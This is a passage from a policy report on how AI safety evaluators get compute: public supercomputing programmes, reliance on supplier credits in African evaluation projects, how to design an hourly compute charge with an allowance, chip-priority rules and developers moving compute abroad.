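Public supercomputers could let evaluators work without depending on commercial suppliers, at least for models whose weights are public. The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and software from federal agencies and companies. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and is now becoming permanent, and its partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026). Bruch (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre in San Diego. The centre will coordinate NAIRR's suppliers and run the portal where researchers apply, but GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says the centre won't buy hardware.

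The best available figures for NAIRR's size come from Granted AI, a company that helps people apply for grants. Its *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* puts NAIRR's total capacity near 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) and says NAIRR has served 900 teams and allocates computing time monthly. If the capacity figure refers to the 16-bit operations common in AI training, it equals about 3,800 H100s, and OpenAI had roughly 450 times as much at the end of 2025.

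According to a separate listing by Granted AI, a project receives computing time worth between $30,000 and $500,000. The maximum would cover the low-case evaluation of Llama but only a third of the high-case one. The cloud company Voltage Park contributed a million H100-hours to the programme, enough for 29 low-case evaluations or almost two high-case ones if nobody else used the hours.

Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to the H100, and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. Researchers apply for free time through public calls, and the government plans to expand the programme 20-fold by 2030. The government also plans to guarantee AISI dedicated access to public compute, which gives AISI an advantage over other British evaluators.

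The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys and runs supercomputers with EU and national money. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips similar to those in Isambard-AI. When EuroHPC opened its AI programme to companies in 2025, it offered a small trial allocation, a fast lane for up to 50,000 GPU-hours and a slower route for anything bigger. A small evaluation company could run the low-case test through the fast lane, but the high-case test would need 11 times that route's limit.

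CalCompute, California's proposed public computing cluster, is still mainly a plan. The state's 2025 frontier AI law asked a consortium to design the cluster and report by January 2027, but only if the legislature provided the money.

It is unclear how much time on these machines goes to safety evaluation. A government could make the amount explicit by reserving a share. Setting aside a tenth of Isambard-AI, for instance, would give evaluators 4.8 million chip-hours a year, enough for eight of the high-case tests.

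### Free credits and short projects

Developers and cloud companies often give researchers free credits. These make good research possible on small budgets, but they also let the supplier decide who can continue. METR, a well-known American evaluator, faces this problem with its free tokens, and Adan and colleagues show how it affects evaluators with fewer alternatives.

The researchers examined 12 AI evaluation projects concerning Africa, chosen from more than 200 candidate sources dating from late 2022 to the end of 2025. For each project, they asked who decided what to test and who controlled the computing power, data, money and access to models. They treated a grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasted, but gave evaluators less credit for free computing power that a supplier could withdraw.

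An African research community designed Uhura, a benchmark that tests models in African languages. The community used free credits from OpenAI to test models that included OpenAI's, and several of the benchmark's co-authors worked for a model provider. Another benchmark, IrokoBench, needed five sources of computing time, each with its own application and expiry date. Nothing in the study suggests that suppliers changed any results, but an evaluator who needs more credits next year may have a reason to choose a gentler test.

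All 12 projects ran on temporary resources. None documented having its own compute together with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate to assess AI used in Africa. Kenya's AI Safety Institute came closest, with the team and the mandate but no documented compute. When funding ends, an evaluator may still have its published results, but it can't test the next version of the model, and the staff who learned to test the last one may have to leave.

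The studies often used very little compute. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 GPU-hours, which would cost around $55 at October's H100 price, for a study of speech recognition. Another project, on foetal ultrasound scans from five African countries, ran on one consumer graphics card in Spain. The African hospitals supplied the scans, but nobody there had a role in designing or running the evaluation, and more computing time would not have changed that.

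Adan and colleagues also looked at three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. In 2025 Kenya's institute wrote new tests of whether AI agents would help with fraud and phishing, but the lead institutes ran them and supplied the scoring tools. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenyan staff were best placed to check the Kiswahili results. Canada has no documented role in running models either, so national wealth alone doesn't explain the division of work. The study relies on published documents, so it can't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

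Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their main finding, that independence follows control over resources, is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical result. But the practical point about time doesn't depend on the definition. A compute charge could raise money for decades and still leave evaluators insecure if the fund paid them one evaluation at a time. Some of the money should go to multi-year grants that cover staff and guaranteed computing time, with renewal terms settled in advance.

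### Small developers and the cost of crossing a threshold

Sastry and colleagues warn that governing AI through compute could concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing. A training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt almost everyone. A run of that size takes 69 million H100-hours at 40 percent of peak speed. It would occupy all of NAIRR's capacity for about two years, so no university is likely to reach the threshold with public computing time.

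Most nonprofit open-weight projects, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download, would also be exempt. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1 percent of the threshold. The law would also have to protect people who adapt such models. If it counted the original developer's computation, a university that fine-tuned a very large open model over a weekend could owe the charge. The law could follow European Commission guidelines, under which someone who modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

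The harder case is a young company growing toward the frontier. Suppose the fee is 1 cent per H100-equivalent hour, and the law applies it to any company that uses more than 500 million hours a year. A company that passes 500 million hours would pay for all its hours under a hard threshold, but only for the excess under a tax-free allowance.

| Hours a year | Cost of renting them at $2.74 | Charge with a hard threshold | Charge with an allowance |
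|---|---|---|---|
| 300m | $822m | None | None |
| 499m | $1,367m | None | None |
| 501m | $1,373m | $5.01m | $0.01m |
| 1bn | $2,740m | $10m | $5m |
| 15.3bn (about OpenAI's capacity) | $41,900m | $153m | $148m |

A company that grows from 499 million to 501 million hours pays $5.5 million more in rent. The hard threshold adds another $5 million, nearly doubling the price of those last 2 million hours, so the company has a good reason to stop growing or hide some of its use. With the allowance, the charge adds only $10,000.

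The allowance costs the fund very little because a few companies use most of the compute. The five developers in Epoch's estimates would each save $5 million, for a total of $25 million. Raising the rate from 0.93 to 0.98 cents would recover the loss. If training compute determines which companies are liable, the charge should therefore include an allowance in hours. A company that trained its first model above 10²⁶ FLOP would then owe little or nothing until it used a lot of compute. Related companies should share a single allowance.

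With an allowance, the charge could be more generous to entrants than the main alternative, which is to make every developer buy its own evaluations. If each developer had to buy two a year at the high-case price of $8.5 million each, OpenAI and a company using a billion hours of compute would both pay $17 million. Under the charge, the smaller company would pay $5 million and OpenAI $148 million. OpenAI could fairly complain that it was paying to test its competitors. The best reply is that much of the money goes on new tests, baselines and incident response, which also protect everyone from the largest developers' systems, and that using more compute roughly means creating more to test. That reply is weaker for a large developer with a harmless product than for one that sells agents able to attack computer networks.

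Open-weight developers would have an advantage because they would pay for the hours they used to train a model, but not for the hours others used to run it. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025 and half for serving customers, so a developer that did as much research and training but gave away its weights and served nobody would owe about half as much. Yet testing before release matters more for open weights, because the developer can't take them back, so the fund shouldn't make the amount of testing depend on how much a developer pays.

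A large cloud company already has staff who could prepare accelerator-hour returns, but a smaller company using 600 million hours might owe $1 million and spend nearly as much proving it. Letting small payers use their cloud bills instead of detailed logs would reduce that cost.

### Whether chips matter more than the charge

Many people in the industry would say that a small charge matters little because access to chips decides who can compete, and the figures largely support this view. A newcomer that wanted as much compute as SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, would need 5.4 billion chip-hours a year. Renting them would cost $14.8 billion at October's price, and a fee of 1 cent an hour would add $54 million. The 22 percent rise in H100 rents in the month before 7 September added about 59 cents an hour.

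A newcomer might not find the chips it needs at any reasonable price. The five largest owners have more than two-thirds of the world's compute, and they have to supply their own products and existing customers first. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025. Chipmakers can't quickly supply much more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes an increasingly strained supply chain. Epoch AI also points out that AI spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a much faster build-up would require dramatic economic changes.

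This is a good answer to the claim that a charge of 1 cent would protect large developers from competition. It is a weaker answer for a company that makes thin profits and also pays electricity taxes, property taxes and import tariffs on the same machines. It also doesn't rule out newcomers who find ways to use less compute. According to Stanford HAI's report, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. A developer that needs less compute for the same results would pay less under an hourly charge, and its model might fall below a training threshold even if it were dangerous.

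### Priority for scarce chips

A charge on large developers doesn't give anyone else chips, but a government can decide who gets scarce chips by giving some buyers priority. The United States did this to a limited extent in its January 2026 rule on H200 exports to China. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, exporters have to certify that their sales won't delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for those customers. The think tank estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, and noted that the rule gave no method for checking the certifications.

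It is hard to check the condition that H200 exports to China not reduce American supply, because an exported chip may use memory that could have gone into another chip, even if it wasn't taken from an American order. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests converting each export into the wafers, memory and packaging it needs, then comparing those amounts with the world's supply. The condition matters less now that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China.

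Congress has considered going further. The GAIN AI Act would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026, but it still had to pass both chambers.

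Putting all American customers ahead of Chinese ones does little for an American evaluator. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 chips. Chinese buyers want 300, a large cloud company wants 1,000 and an evaluator wants 20. Even with the Chinese buyers last in line, the evaluator would still be behind the cloud company, which can offer a bigger and longer contract.

A more useful rule would reserve a small amount of computing power for evaluators, universities and perhaps new developers, who would pay the market price. The high-case budget includes about $90 million a year for compute. At $2.74 an hour, that would rent about 3,700 H100s all year, or 0.06 percent of what the five developers used in December 2025. Reserving 0.1 percent would therefore meet the evaluators' needs with some to spare. Payment in kind could do the same without a separate rule for chip makers.

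Some companies would try to use any reserved computing power to avoid waiting for their own. To prevent this, the fund's administrator could issue certificates only for work it had assigned and forbid evaluators from reselling the time. Officials would find it harder to favour new developers fairly, because they would have to choose which ones deserved chips that other companies wanted just as much.

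### Moving the computing abroad

Developers can avoid a national charge by moving some of their computing abroad without moving their staff. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, has done this to get advanced chips despite US export controls, using 36,000 GPUs in Malaysia through a cloud company, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*.

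The United States could act alone more easily than any other country. Most AI compute is there, and all five developers in Epoch's estimates are American. A small country that charged for computing within its borders might collect very little before companies built their next data centre in a neighbouring country. Foreseeing this, both countries' governments might decide against a charge, even if each wanted one.

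Countries could keep developers from moving computing abroad to lower the charge by agreeing on a minimum rate. Suppose the minimum is 1 cent per accelerator-hour, and an American developer moves a billion accelerator-hours to a country that charges 0.4 cents. The developer pays $4 million there and the remaining 0.6 cents per hour, or $6 million, to the United States, so the move saves nothing. If the other country charged the full cent, the United States would collect nothing, and the developer wouldn't pay twice for the same hours.

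The global minimum tax on company profits, agreed in 2021, lets other countries collect the difference when a large multinational pays less than 15 percent in one country. But in January 2026, after pressure from Washington, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the main rules for collecting it. A similar agreement to charge for compute would leave out the companies that matter most if it exempted American groups.

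Countries that joined could also accept one another's evaluations, so that developers would not have to repeat the same test for each government. They could spend part of the revenue on evaluation in countries with little compute. Five percent of the reference budget, for example, would be $25 million a year, enough to give several institutes like Kenya's their own machines and permanent staff. Rich countries would have to let those institutes choose some of the tests to avoid repeating the arrangement that Adan and colleagues criticise.

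China is unlikely to join at first, and critics could say that a charge would help its developers catch up. The charge would be only about a third of 1 percent of compute costs, so that help would be small compared with the existing gap in access to chips. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can generally rent compute abroad legally, and a charge on cloud companies in participating countries would also reach Chinese developers that rented there. Officials would need to know who those customers were, however. ChinaTalk wants cloud companies to identify their customers so that the United States can see how much foreign compute China uses. Tax officials would need much the same records to find out how many hours any developer, Chinese or American, used overseas.
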